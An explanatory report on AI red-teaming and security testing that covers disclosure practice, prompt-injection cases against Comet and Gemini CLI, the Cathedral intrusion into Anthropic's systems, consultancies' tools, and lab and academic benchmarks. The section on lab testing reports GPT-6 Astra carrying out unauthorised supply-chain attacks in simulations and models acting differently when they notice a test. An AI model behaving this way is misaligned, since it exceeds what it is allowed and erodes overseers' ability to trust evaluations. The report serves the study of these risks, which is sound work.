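Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product first, then publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. An unpaid researcher can set a date and publish even if the maker does nothing, but a consultancy paid by the maker may be bound by confidentiality. Under NetSPI's terms, that duty continues indefinitely after the engagement ends, so a client who never fixes a flaw can still keep it secret.

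The public cases involving AI products show how much the delay can vary.

| Finder | Product | Maker learned of the flaw | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, unpaid | Comet | 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 26 days |
| Tracebit, unpaid | Gemini CLI | 27 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 31 days |
| LayerX, unpaid | Comet | 27 August 2025 | Early October 2025 | Five to six weeks |
| Trail of Bits, paid | Comet | Around April 2025 | 20 February 2026 | About ten months |

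The three unpaid teams all published within about six weeks, while publication of the paid test depended on the client's consent. Four cases are too few to establish a norm, and the paid test took place before Comet launched, when there were no ordinary users to warn.

NCC Group's terms permit disclosure "in the national or public interest", which could allow a firm to act without a client's agreement. A consultancy might invoke this clause if a client refused to fix a dangerous flaw. However, the terms do not define the phrase, and a firm that relied on it would risk being sued and losing the trust of its other clients.

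Flaws in a supplier's product are even harder to make public. NetSPI's terms for its attack-surface service, which monitors a client's systems for exposure to attackers, make the client responsible for telling its suppliers about any flaws. Many companies rent the model behind their AI application. If similar terms covered a test of such an application, and the testers found an attack that worked on the model itself, the model's developer might hear about it only if the client passed it on. Other companies using the model might never hear about it. One way to inform them all is to publish the attack with the client's details removed.

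### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

AI companies have responded inconsistently to security reports about their products. Google gave top priority to a flaw that Tracebit found in Gemini CLI but dismissed the invisible-text attack as social engineering. Perplexity at first saw no security impact in LayerX's demonstration of email theft.

A security team would normally ask whether the attacker gained access to something that belonged to someone else. By that test, the prompt injections against Comet exploited a vulnerability because they gave a stranger the contents of a user's inbox. A user who persuades a chatbot to write an insulting poem hasn't gained access to anything of someone else's, even if the poem embarrasses the company.

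The test works less well for jailbreaks that make a model help with cyber attacks or weapons. The attacker may not touch another customer's data, but people outside the product could suffer serious harm. A bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, would miss such jailbreaks if its rules covered only unauthorised access. If it paid for every working prompt, it could pay for hundreds of prompts that exploit the same weakness. Paying for a new class of attack, or for a method that defeats a particular safeguard across many requests, would avoid most of this duplication.

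The severity of an injection also depends on what the model can access. Kroll notes that a low-risk prompt injection can become serious when an attacker combines it with another flaw in the application. The same injected sentence might be trivial in a chatbot with no tools but critical in an assistant that can read email, so a bounty programme cannot judge its severity from the wording alone.

### Why embargoes work poorly for prompt injection

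An embargo keeps a flaw secret until a fix is ready. This makes sense for ordinary software because publishing the flaw early helps attackers while users can do little to protect themselves. Once the maker has released a patch, publishing the flaw encourages users to install it.

Prompt injection has no equivalent patch. A developer can train a model to resist a known attack or add a filter that catches it, but a reworded version may still work, as the BrowseSafe++ tests showed. An embargo that lasted until the weakness was gone might therefore never end, since blocking the original wording is little evidence that the weakness is gone.

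Brave published its attack on Perplexity's Comet after a test suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, but later found the fix incomplete. Perplexity runs the assistant on its own servers and can change it at any time, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an attack failed because of a repair, an unrelated update or chance.

Secrecy also means that other companies with the same weakness get no warning, which was part of the argument for publishing the image-scaling attack. Even when a finding is kept secret, others can make similar discoveries, as Brave did within weeks of Comet's launch.

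A short embargo is still worthwhile when the company that makes the assistant can use the time to limit the damage. In a few weeks, it may be able to block a known exploit, require confirmation before the assistant sends data, or disconnect a dangerous tool. The researcher can then explain how the attack works but withhold the exact text. Waiting much longer mainly keeps users from learning about a risk they could reduce themselves, for instance by not giving an assistant access to their email.

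### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed that people can disagree about permission to test even when the flaws are easy to fix. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security startup that four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded months earlier.

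In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) describes Cathedral's test as part of Anthropic's authorised vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find. Cathedral's draft report said that its agents had reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The agents got in through ordinary software for tasks such as sales and administration, and did not attack Claude.

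Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. These held some business contact details and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

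The two companies disagree about three things:

- **The rules.** Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.
- **The difficulty.** Cathedral stresses that its agents needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route.
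- **The importance.** Cathedral calls the result a wake-up call for American companies and sees a serious gap between new methods of attack and existing defences. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

Cathedral's reply on the rules does not fully answer Anthropic's accusation, because a tester can read very little data and still fail to report everything it did. But the accusation is hard to assess, because the press accounts do not identify the rule Cathedral allegedly broke and Cathedral's report was still a draft. Chowdhary believes neither side's account has been independently confirmed.

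Paid engagements normally settle permission to test third-party software in advance. NCC Group's clients must obtain any consent needed from outside suppliers before a test begins, and Cognisys has its clients confirm that they own the systems or have the owner's permission. Anthropic can invite strangers to attack its own systems, but it may not be able to authorise them to attack another company's product. A standing programme therefore needs to state whether suppliers' software is in scope and how far a tester may go after getting in.

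Both sides have interests at stake. Cathedral sells security tools, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the company has contracts with at least three federal agencies and a valuation of $1.4 billion. Anthropic has its reputation for security to protect. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation and concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He thinks connections to outside software are a difficult risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

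Cathedral notified the suppliers and withheld their names for security reasons. Anthropic disabled the affected software and switched it back on after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, 凤凰网 reports. Cathedral had reported its findings earlier in October, and the story became public less than four weeks later, on 26 October.

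## What the firms gain by giving tools away

Consultancies find it hard to sell themselves because most of their best work is confidential, but they can show prospective clients a free tool or a published benchmark. They may also hope to recruit staff, get help from outside programmers, test more cheaply, or set the standard by which clients judge their rivals. No firm appears to have published figures linking a contract or a hire to a free LLM tool, so the evidence for these gains is mostly the firms' stated aims and the way they combine free and paid work.

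### What is free and what is not

Praetorian's "12 Caesars" campaign gave away one tool a week. Of the first ten, only the first two, Julius and Augustus, are specifically for AI systems. The others do jobs such as finding passwords in code, identifying network services and testing cloud accounts. Praetorian says it built all of them for its own testers, to solve problems they kept meeting at Fortune 500 clients. It publishes them under the Apache 2.0 licence, so rival consultancies can use them too.

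Praetorian also calls the tools "the offensive toolchain behind Praetorian Guard", its paid platform, which it says contains 87 security tools. When Julius finds a tool server on a client's network, Guard automatically starts Augustus with suitable settings, supplies any stored login and shows the results alongside those of its other scanners. Someone with only the free programs can run similar tests, but has to connect the steps and manage the logins themselves.

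| Firm | Free | Paid or private |
|---|---|---|
| Praetorian | Julius, Augustus and the other campaign tools | The Guard platform and the testers' time |
| NetSPI | A paper with scores for 23 models | Detailed results by technique, monthly tests of a client's model, tests of applications |
| Trail of Bits | Anamorpher, a public collection of AI workflows, audit reports that clients have cleared | An internal collection of AI workflows, all other audit reports |

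NetSPI's benchmark resembles a sample of its paid service. NetSPI sells "benchmark and jailbreak testing", with security metrics and trends from month to month.

The free and paid parts of Trail of Bits's work are harder to separate. *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, by chief executive Guido, describes how the firm rebuilt its work around AI. The firm writes its auditors' expertise into "skills", which are reusable instructions for an AI agent, with examples and a way to check the result. Guido says that the firm has open-sourced most of its system, but Guido's count of 201 skills combines a public collection with an internal one, without giving the number in each. The internal collection has more than 20 plugins for particular kinds of flaw, which are probably among the most useful to a competitor.

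One reason the firms give so much away may be that free tools increase demand for what they sell. A scanner can produce thousands of results, and somebody has to decide which are real. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) argues that finding bugs is now the easy part of security work, and that the expensive part is confirming them, judging their severity and writing fixes that a project will accept. If so, a firm can give away bug-finding tools and charge for the rest of the work. This motive is an inference, since none of the firms states it. The strategy would stop working if AI also became good at confirming and fixing bugs.

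### Winning clients and staff

MDSec, another penetration-testing firm, openly uses a book to sell its services. MDSec's *Large Language Models* presents the firm's LLM testing as the work of the company behind *The Web Application Hacker's Handbook*. It mentions no free LLM tool, so a firm can also build its reputation on a book and keep its software private.

Trail of Bits' publications have attracted attention. The host of a programme from the technology publisher O'Reilly first heard of Guido through a video of a talk about the firm's use of AI. O'Reilly has followed his approach ever since and invited him to repeat the talk for its own audience. This is good evidence of publicity, but O'Reilly does not say that it hired the firm.

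Guido puts the firm's revenue at $8 million per salesperson, against an industry benchmark of $2 million to $4 million, and notes that the sales team uses the same collections of skills. Publishing may have contributed, because clients who already know a firm's work need less persuading. But Guido does not claim this, and a firm can also raise its revenue per salesperson by employing fewer salespeople.

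Some of this publishing seems intended to attract recruits. Guido's article ends with advertisements for two jobs, one of them leading a team of about 15 consultants. Trail of Bits also lets new staff publish under their own names. One engineer wrote on its blog about finding two serious flaws in NVIDIA software during a routine exercise for new employees. Such articles probably appeal to researchers who want public credit, but there are no figures for how many people applied or accepted jobs because of them.

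### Cheaper tests and outside help

Guido reports that, for some clients, auditors using AI went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. AI initially discovers about a fifth of all the bugs the firm reports to clients, and an auditor checks each one. The figure of 200 applies only where the client's code and the scope of the engagement suit this method, and bug counts do not measure severity.

Those savings explain why a firm would build tools, but it would get most of the savings even if it kept the tools private. Publishing lowers its costs further only if outsiders improve the tools. Both firms hope for this. Praetorian invites programmers to contribute tests for products that its tools don't yet cover, and Guido says the public skills let other people validate and improve his firm's methods.

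It is unclear how much outside help the firms get. Praetorian's Augustus received 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and only one issue, the usual way for users to report a fault, in 30 days, according to July 2026 figures from the tracking site SourcePulse. SourcePulse does not separate employees from outsiders, but so many changes and so few reports suggest that Praetorian's own staff wrote most of the changes.

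Trail of Bits also contributes to other people's software, and in 2025 more than 90 outside projects accepted over 375 of its changes. Three of those projects, Sigstore, pyca/cryptography and the Python package index PyPI, were among the first 19 in a programme that OpenAI helped fund in 2026. The earlier contributions may have made the projects' maintainers more willing to take part, though neither company says so.

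A prize sometimes helps pay for a free tool. Trail of Bits won $3 million as runner-up in a US government contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. It released its entry, Buttercup, as open source after the contest, when secrecy no longer gave it an advantage.

### Setting the standard

If clients adopted one firm's test as their standard, that firm would know the method best and its rivals would have to explain their results in its terms. Bishop Fox hoped its tool Broken Hill would become this kind of standard for LLM testing. NetSPI could gain by retaining clients who buy monthly scores, since a competitor's scores would probably not be comparable with the earlier ones.

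None of these releases appears to have become a standard. A standard needs maintenance and users, and the table shows what is known about both, though GitHub stars are a better measure of interest than of use.

| Release | Upkeep | Interest or use |
|---|---|---|
| Broken Hill | No update between 18 December 2024 and April 2026 | Unknown |
| NetSPI's benchmark | No change between 16 December 2024 and August 2025 | No open comments or corrections in August 2025 |
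| Spikee | New dataset dated January 2026; Reversec still updates the tool | Unknown |
| Anamorpher | Conference demonstration in late 2025 | Eighth among the firm's repositories by stars |
| Augustus | 64 pull requests in 30 days, July 2026 | 253 stars |
| garak, from NVIDIA | Updated within a day of the July 2026 count | About 8,000 stars |
| promptfoo, from OpenAI | Still maintained | 130,000 developers a month in March 2026 |

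Augustus has attracted much less public interest than garak. It averaged about 50 new stars a month in its first five months, but gained only 18 in the last 30 days of that period. Garak has averaged roughly 200 a month over about three years. Augustus might still be popular with professional testers, who can use a tool without starring it. No comparable figures are available for Jailbreaker, and download counts are missing for all the consultancies' tools.

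Spikee and Augustus, which their makers use in paid work, have stayed active, possibly because each engagement exposes faults that the firm needs to fix anyway. But NetSPI also sells benchmarking and has left its public paper unchanged, and Augustus is too new to show whether Praetorian will maintain it for long.

### What a testing firm gains from bad results

A consultancy that sells tests benefits when its published results make AI look dangerous. NetSPI's claim that every model will break eventually is also an argument for buying regular tests. This incentive could affect which attacks a firm includes, how readily its judge counts an attack as successful, and whether the firm publishes a test that found nothing.

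At least some of the known errors made targets look safer than they were. Praetorian corrected several of these in Augustus. A firm that only wanted alarming results would have noticed them sooner. They seem more like ordinary bugs than a sales tactic, although Praetorian also had a commercial reason to fix them.

Clients, however, can give a firm reason to soften what it publishes. A consultancy usually needs a client's consent to publish, and it wants to be hired again. Trail of Bits' account of the Comet audit includes praise from Perplexity's security lead but reports no retest or success rates. There is no evidence that Perplexity asked the firm to leave anything out, but a public account that both companies approved is likely to be more favorable to the client than a private report.

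Trail of Bits has more freedom to criticise companies that have not hired it. It has published attacks on GitHub's Copilot agent and ways to bypass a Cisco scanner that checks agent skills for malicious content. But a company it criticises could later become a client or partner.

A firm that embarrasses one lab may quickly find another eager to work with it. On 26 October 2026, the press reported Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. On 2 November, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced that Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's own defences. In the announcement, Cathedral's chief executive praised OpenAI for "setting an important example". Nothing suggests that the prospect of this work influenced the earlier test.

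### Trail of Bits and OpenAI

Trail of Bits has closer ties to an AI lab than the other firms are known to have. On 22 June 2026 it launched Patch the Planet with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The firm was using OpenAI's models, not testing them. These included GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that OpenAI offers only to vetted companies and researchers.

The project began with a five-day sprint by 25 Trail of Bits engineers, about a fifth of the firm's staff, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* (2026). OpenAI gives the firm unmetered access to its models and funding, though neither company has given the amount in its announcements. Each participating open-source project gets a week of an engineer's time, written fixes and six months of ChatGPT Pro for selected maintainers.

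In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, submitted 64 pull requests and filed 51 public issues. The projects had already accepted 37 of the changes. By 5 November, Trail of Bits was reporting much larger totals:

| Patch the Planet, 5 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 72 |
| Issues reported | 2,055 |
| Issues awaiting a fix | 1,376 |
| Fixes written | 679 |
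| Fixes accepted by the projects | 472 |

The projects had accepted 70% of the fixes written and were still considering the rest. That is a good record, but it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because the issues with a fix and those awaiting one add up to exactly 2,055, which leaves no category for reports that a project rejected.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models produce many false positives and says that Trail of Bits' engineers manually checked every security issue before submitting it. This account suits both companies, because OpenAI can say that its models find real flaws and Trail of Bits can say that clients still need experts to check the results. The account may well be true, and several maintainers praised the reports for their accuracy, but Trail of Bits chose which testimonials to publish.

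GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimated that the same work would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks, but OpenAI reported the firm's estimate as "at least several weeks".

Access to a lab's restricted models may matter to a consultancy as much as money. The lab decides who gets them, and a firm that has them can offer work that competitors without them cannot match. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a separate OpenAI programme lets approved security companies use the company's models in services for their customers. A firm could hesitate to publish an attack on OpenAI's products if it feared losing such access, though no case is known. Trail of Bits has also standardised its staff on Anthropic's Claude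 Code, so it depends on tools from two competing labs.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for the outside organisations that evaluate its models. The announcements of Patch the Planet describe no similar rules. Such rules matter less when a firm is repairing open-source software, but they would become important if Trail of Bits later tested an OpenAI product or published an attack on a competitor's.

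### How far openness and reputation help

A firm can defend its tool by pointing out that anyone may check the open code. This works well for Augustus and Spikee, since an outsider can read the attacks, replace the judge and rerun the test. It does not work for NetSPI's benchmark or the Comet audit, because neither firm published what an outsider would need to repeat the test. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The best independent tests of scanners have examined garak, not Augustus.

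False alarms can also lose a consultancy business, because a client is less likely to hire the firm again if its own engineers cannot reproduce a reported flaw. This gives the firm a strong reason to check an individual finding, such as a stolen email, but a much weaker reason to check a benchmark, since few readers would notice a judge's occasional mistakes, even if they changed the ranking.

Labs and product vendors also have conflicts of interest. A lab wants its models to look safe, and a company that sells guardrails wants models to look unsafe without them. These conflicts do not make a consultancy's results more reliable, but it is useful to compare results from organisations whose interests differ. If a lab and a firm selling guardrails both find that a model resists an attack, their agreement is much better evidence than either result alone.

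### Who bought the tool makers

Larger companies have bought many of the independent businesses that make AI security tools. SecurityWeek had counted nine such deals in 2025 by the time Zscaler, a cloud security company, bought the red-teaming company SPLX in November. The prices below come mainly from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and several are estimates.

| Company bought | Buyer | Price |
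|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Unknown |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Undisclosed |

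The seven deals with known prices total just over $2 billion. Most of the companies sold defences as well as, or instead of, attack tools, so it is hard to tell from these prices what a scanner alone is worth.

Promptfoo most resembles the consultancies' releases. One of its founders began it as an open-source project, working nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. By the time OpenAI bought it, Promptfoo had 23 employees, and teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tool. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform for running AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the free version would keep supporting models from many developers.

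OpenAI now recommends Promptfoo as a replacement for its own hosted testing service, Evals, which it has scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026 (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*). This could bring Promptfoo many new users, and it means more developers will test OpenAI's models with a tool that OpenAI owns. The code is still open, so developers can check whether it tests other companies' models fairly, and the MIT licence would let others continue the project if OpenAI lost interest.

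The market-research company Sacra argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that neutrality was part of what Promptfoo sold. A company that uses only OpenAI's products may be satisfied with OpenAI's built-in tests, but one that uses several labs' models may want a tester with no reason to favour any of them. The alternatives to Promptfoo that Sacra names include Protect AI and SPLX, which are independent of the labs but belong to security vendors that sell defences against the problems these testers find.

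Consultancies have an opportunity as independent testers, especially of complete applications. They are less likely to become the main suppliers of general tools, since NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI have far more money to maintain free ones and already have larger audiences. AI may also change what consultancies sell. Guido expects Trail of Bits to reconsider its prices and services because charging by the hour makes little sense when some auditors can do far more than others with the same tools.

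Consultancies can also lose their independence. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits. The companies had not settled a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the report. It adds that the firm's founders wanted to turn solutions into open-source tools to counter the security industry's habit of hoarding knowledge. Trail of Bits could still publish tools after a sale, but its audits of OpenAI's competitors would be much harder to regard as independent. Reversec, by contrast, became more independent when WithSecure sold it to an investment firm, because it no longer shares an owner with WithSecure's security products.

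## What consultancies, frontier labs and academics each test for

A firm's owners, its partners and what it set out to test all affect how far readers can trust its results. Consultancies, frontier labs and academic groups use many of the same attacks but usually aim them at different things, and different people can act on the results.

| | Consultancies | Frontier labs | Academic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
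| Object tested | A client's application, or sometimes a bare model | A new model, with and without its safeguards | Models and simple agents that other researchers can run |
| Assumed attacker | An outsider or an ordinary user | A user who wants dangerous help, an outsider who plants text, or the model itself | A user with harmful requests, or an outsider who plants text |
| Harm | Stolen data, unauthorised actions, harmful text | Weapons, large-scale hacking, loss of control over the model, hijacked agents | Harmful text, hijacked agents |
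| Measure of success | A working exploit or an attack success rate | Whether the model has crossed a danger threshold | Attack success rate on a shared set of tests |
| Who acts | The client's engineers | The lab, which can retrain, restrict or withhold the model | Developers and other researchers |

### What labs look for before a release

Labs publish many of their results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs.

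Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the November card for an exercise in which people worked on difficult research tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

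Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. Without that number, outsiders can't check whether the measurements support the conclusion. The participants' answers are also fairly weak evidence, because people may misjudge what they could have done unaided.

A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

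Outside companies supply some of the evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenge. The labels are a poor guide to difficulty for these models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

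Anthropic's Mythos models are its most capable at hacking. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A lab therefore needs to know both what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. A consultancy's clients normally use only the version with safeguards.

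Labs also test for misbehaviour by the model itself, with no outside attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses this risk with arguments rather than a score. Its arguments include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour it has missed is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. By September it rated the risk of newer models as "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests.

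In September the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

A language model might behave better when it notices it is being tested, unlike a web server undergoing a penetration test. Anthropic had investigators examine the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's card for the model gives little idea of how much its behaviour changed, or in which direction. If the model became more careful, it could behave worse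 in real use than the audit suggests.

Labs also routinely test for prompt injection, the main subject of Spikee and the Comet audit. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. According to the model's card, as cited by the company blog Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

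If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts works could be as high as:

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 56%

The share would be lower if a few weak scenarios produced most of the successes, as Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 suggested. If 0.41% is already the share of scenarios that broke within 200 attempts, the model is far more secure. A company choosing a model needs to know what the 0.41% measures.

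### A simulated company network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results of a government test of hacking ability. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into without help. It is modelled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a route for attackers in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

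*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, so the result is convincing despite so few runs. The models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen in its ranges before. In April, the best result on an easier range was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. The model completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI.

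AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

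The three categories of tester are less separate than they look in the first table. SpecterOps, the firm behind Jailbreaker, helped AISI build Zero Energy and sells cyber ranges for testing AI models. It also has ties to OpenAI. *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) explains why the firm backed an OpenAI appeal in August. On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. There is no sign that OpenAI learned anything about Zero Energy in advance.

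### TrustedSec's practice shop

The consultancy TrustedSec has also tested models as attackers, on a much smaller scale. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) tested six models that a firm can run on its own hardware, which would let consultants avoid sending client data to an outside provider. McGrath notes that only about a quarter of the studies in one survey looked at local or small models.

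The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop for security training. Each model got a web address, some guidance and a one-line instruction to act as a penetration tester. It had one tool for sending web requests, another for encoding text, and five to ten turns.

McGrath set eight challenges, two in each of four classes:

- **SQL injection**, which slips a command into a database query, here to log in without a password
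- **Forged login tokens**, which make the shop treat the attacker as an administrator
- **File access**, which means downloading documents that should be off limits
- **Faulty permissions**, such as being able to open another customer's basket

Each model tried every challenge 100 times, for 4,800 runs in all. The judge was a simple rule that checked the shop's response for certain text, such as an administrator's email address.

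| Model | Developer | Pass rate | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 98.5% | 68 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Alibaba | 97.5% | 92 seconds |
| Devstral Small 2 | Mistral | 95.6% | 23 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 92.0% | 50 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | 86.5% | 19 seconds |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 85.4% | 259 seconds |

McGrath had expected pass rates of 60% to 70%. A gap as small as the one between the top two would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so their order means little. The averages also combine very different results on individual challenges. Qwen3-Coder downloaded a restricted file in only 37% of runs, and it often reopened its own basket when it was supposed to open someone else's.

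One of the eight challenges did not measure what its name suggests. The models were supposed to crack a weak secret and forge a token with it, but the shop has no such secret. They usually logged in through SQL injection instead and reused the administrator's genuine token. The judge checked only the response, so 98.5% of the runs passed. Counting every run of this challenge as a failure would lower the combined pass rate for the six models from 92.6% to about 80%. Zero Energy avoids this problem because it was meant to test whether a model could find any way in.

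McGrath had planned 30 challenges but dropped most of them, partly for lack of time and partly because some were impossible with the tools provided. Nemotron scored 85% on one of the impossible challenges without using the intended attack. McGrath also dropped three challenges that required extracting data from the database step by step, after Qwen 3.5 failed all 256 attempts. Including those runs would have lowered Qwen's pass rate from 97.5% to 74%. This skill matters because a client needs to know whether an attacker could copy the customer database as well as whether a login form is vulnerable.

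McGrath calls the pass rates a lower bound, since better descriptions of the tools would probably have helped the models. But the test was easier because all six models already knew about Juice Shop and could describe its flaws, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar shop. The results fit the modest conclusion that these models can reliably check for simple, well-known flaws.

They also provide little information about the strongest models. McGrath reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved the challenges in under ten minutes when it could write its own scripts. The AI Security Institute found that models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap then narrowed, but the comparison did not cover how open models would fare after the latest jumps in closed models' performance.

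TrustedSec can use this benchmark to choose a model for its own tools, much as NetSPI can use EchoBench to choose a testing agent. Neither benchmark measures whether a client's AI product is safe.

### Academic benchmarks

Academic groups need tests that others can repeat. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in 2024 to make jailbreak results comparable. The benchmark covers 510 harmful behaviours, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violations. The researchers ran 18 attack methods, including GCG, against 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked on every model and no defence that stopped every attack.

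HarmBench also standardizes details that earlier studies had left open. For example, the number of tokens a model may write in reply could change the measured success rate by up to 30%, because a short reply may end before the harmful part begins. HarmBench sets the same limit for every evaluation and uses a trained classifier to judge the replies.

HarmBench covers some of the same subjects as a lab's weapons tests, but it measures whether a model complies with a request. A lab also wants to know whether the answer would help someone trying to build a weapon, so Anthropic has people attempt long research tasks. A model could fail HarmBench by giving useless instructions, and one that refuses every request could still have extensive knowledge of the subject.

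AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, is closer to a consultancy's work. It tests agents in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, in which the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. Code checks the state of the simulated world, for instance whether the agent sent money to the attacker, which avoids most of the errors a judge makes when reading prose.

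AgentDojo also records whether the agent finishes the user's task, with and without an attack. The attack success rate alone could make a useless agent look good, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate injection detector lowered this to 8%.

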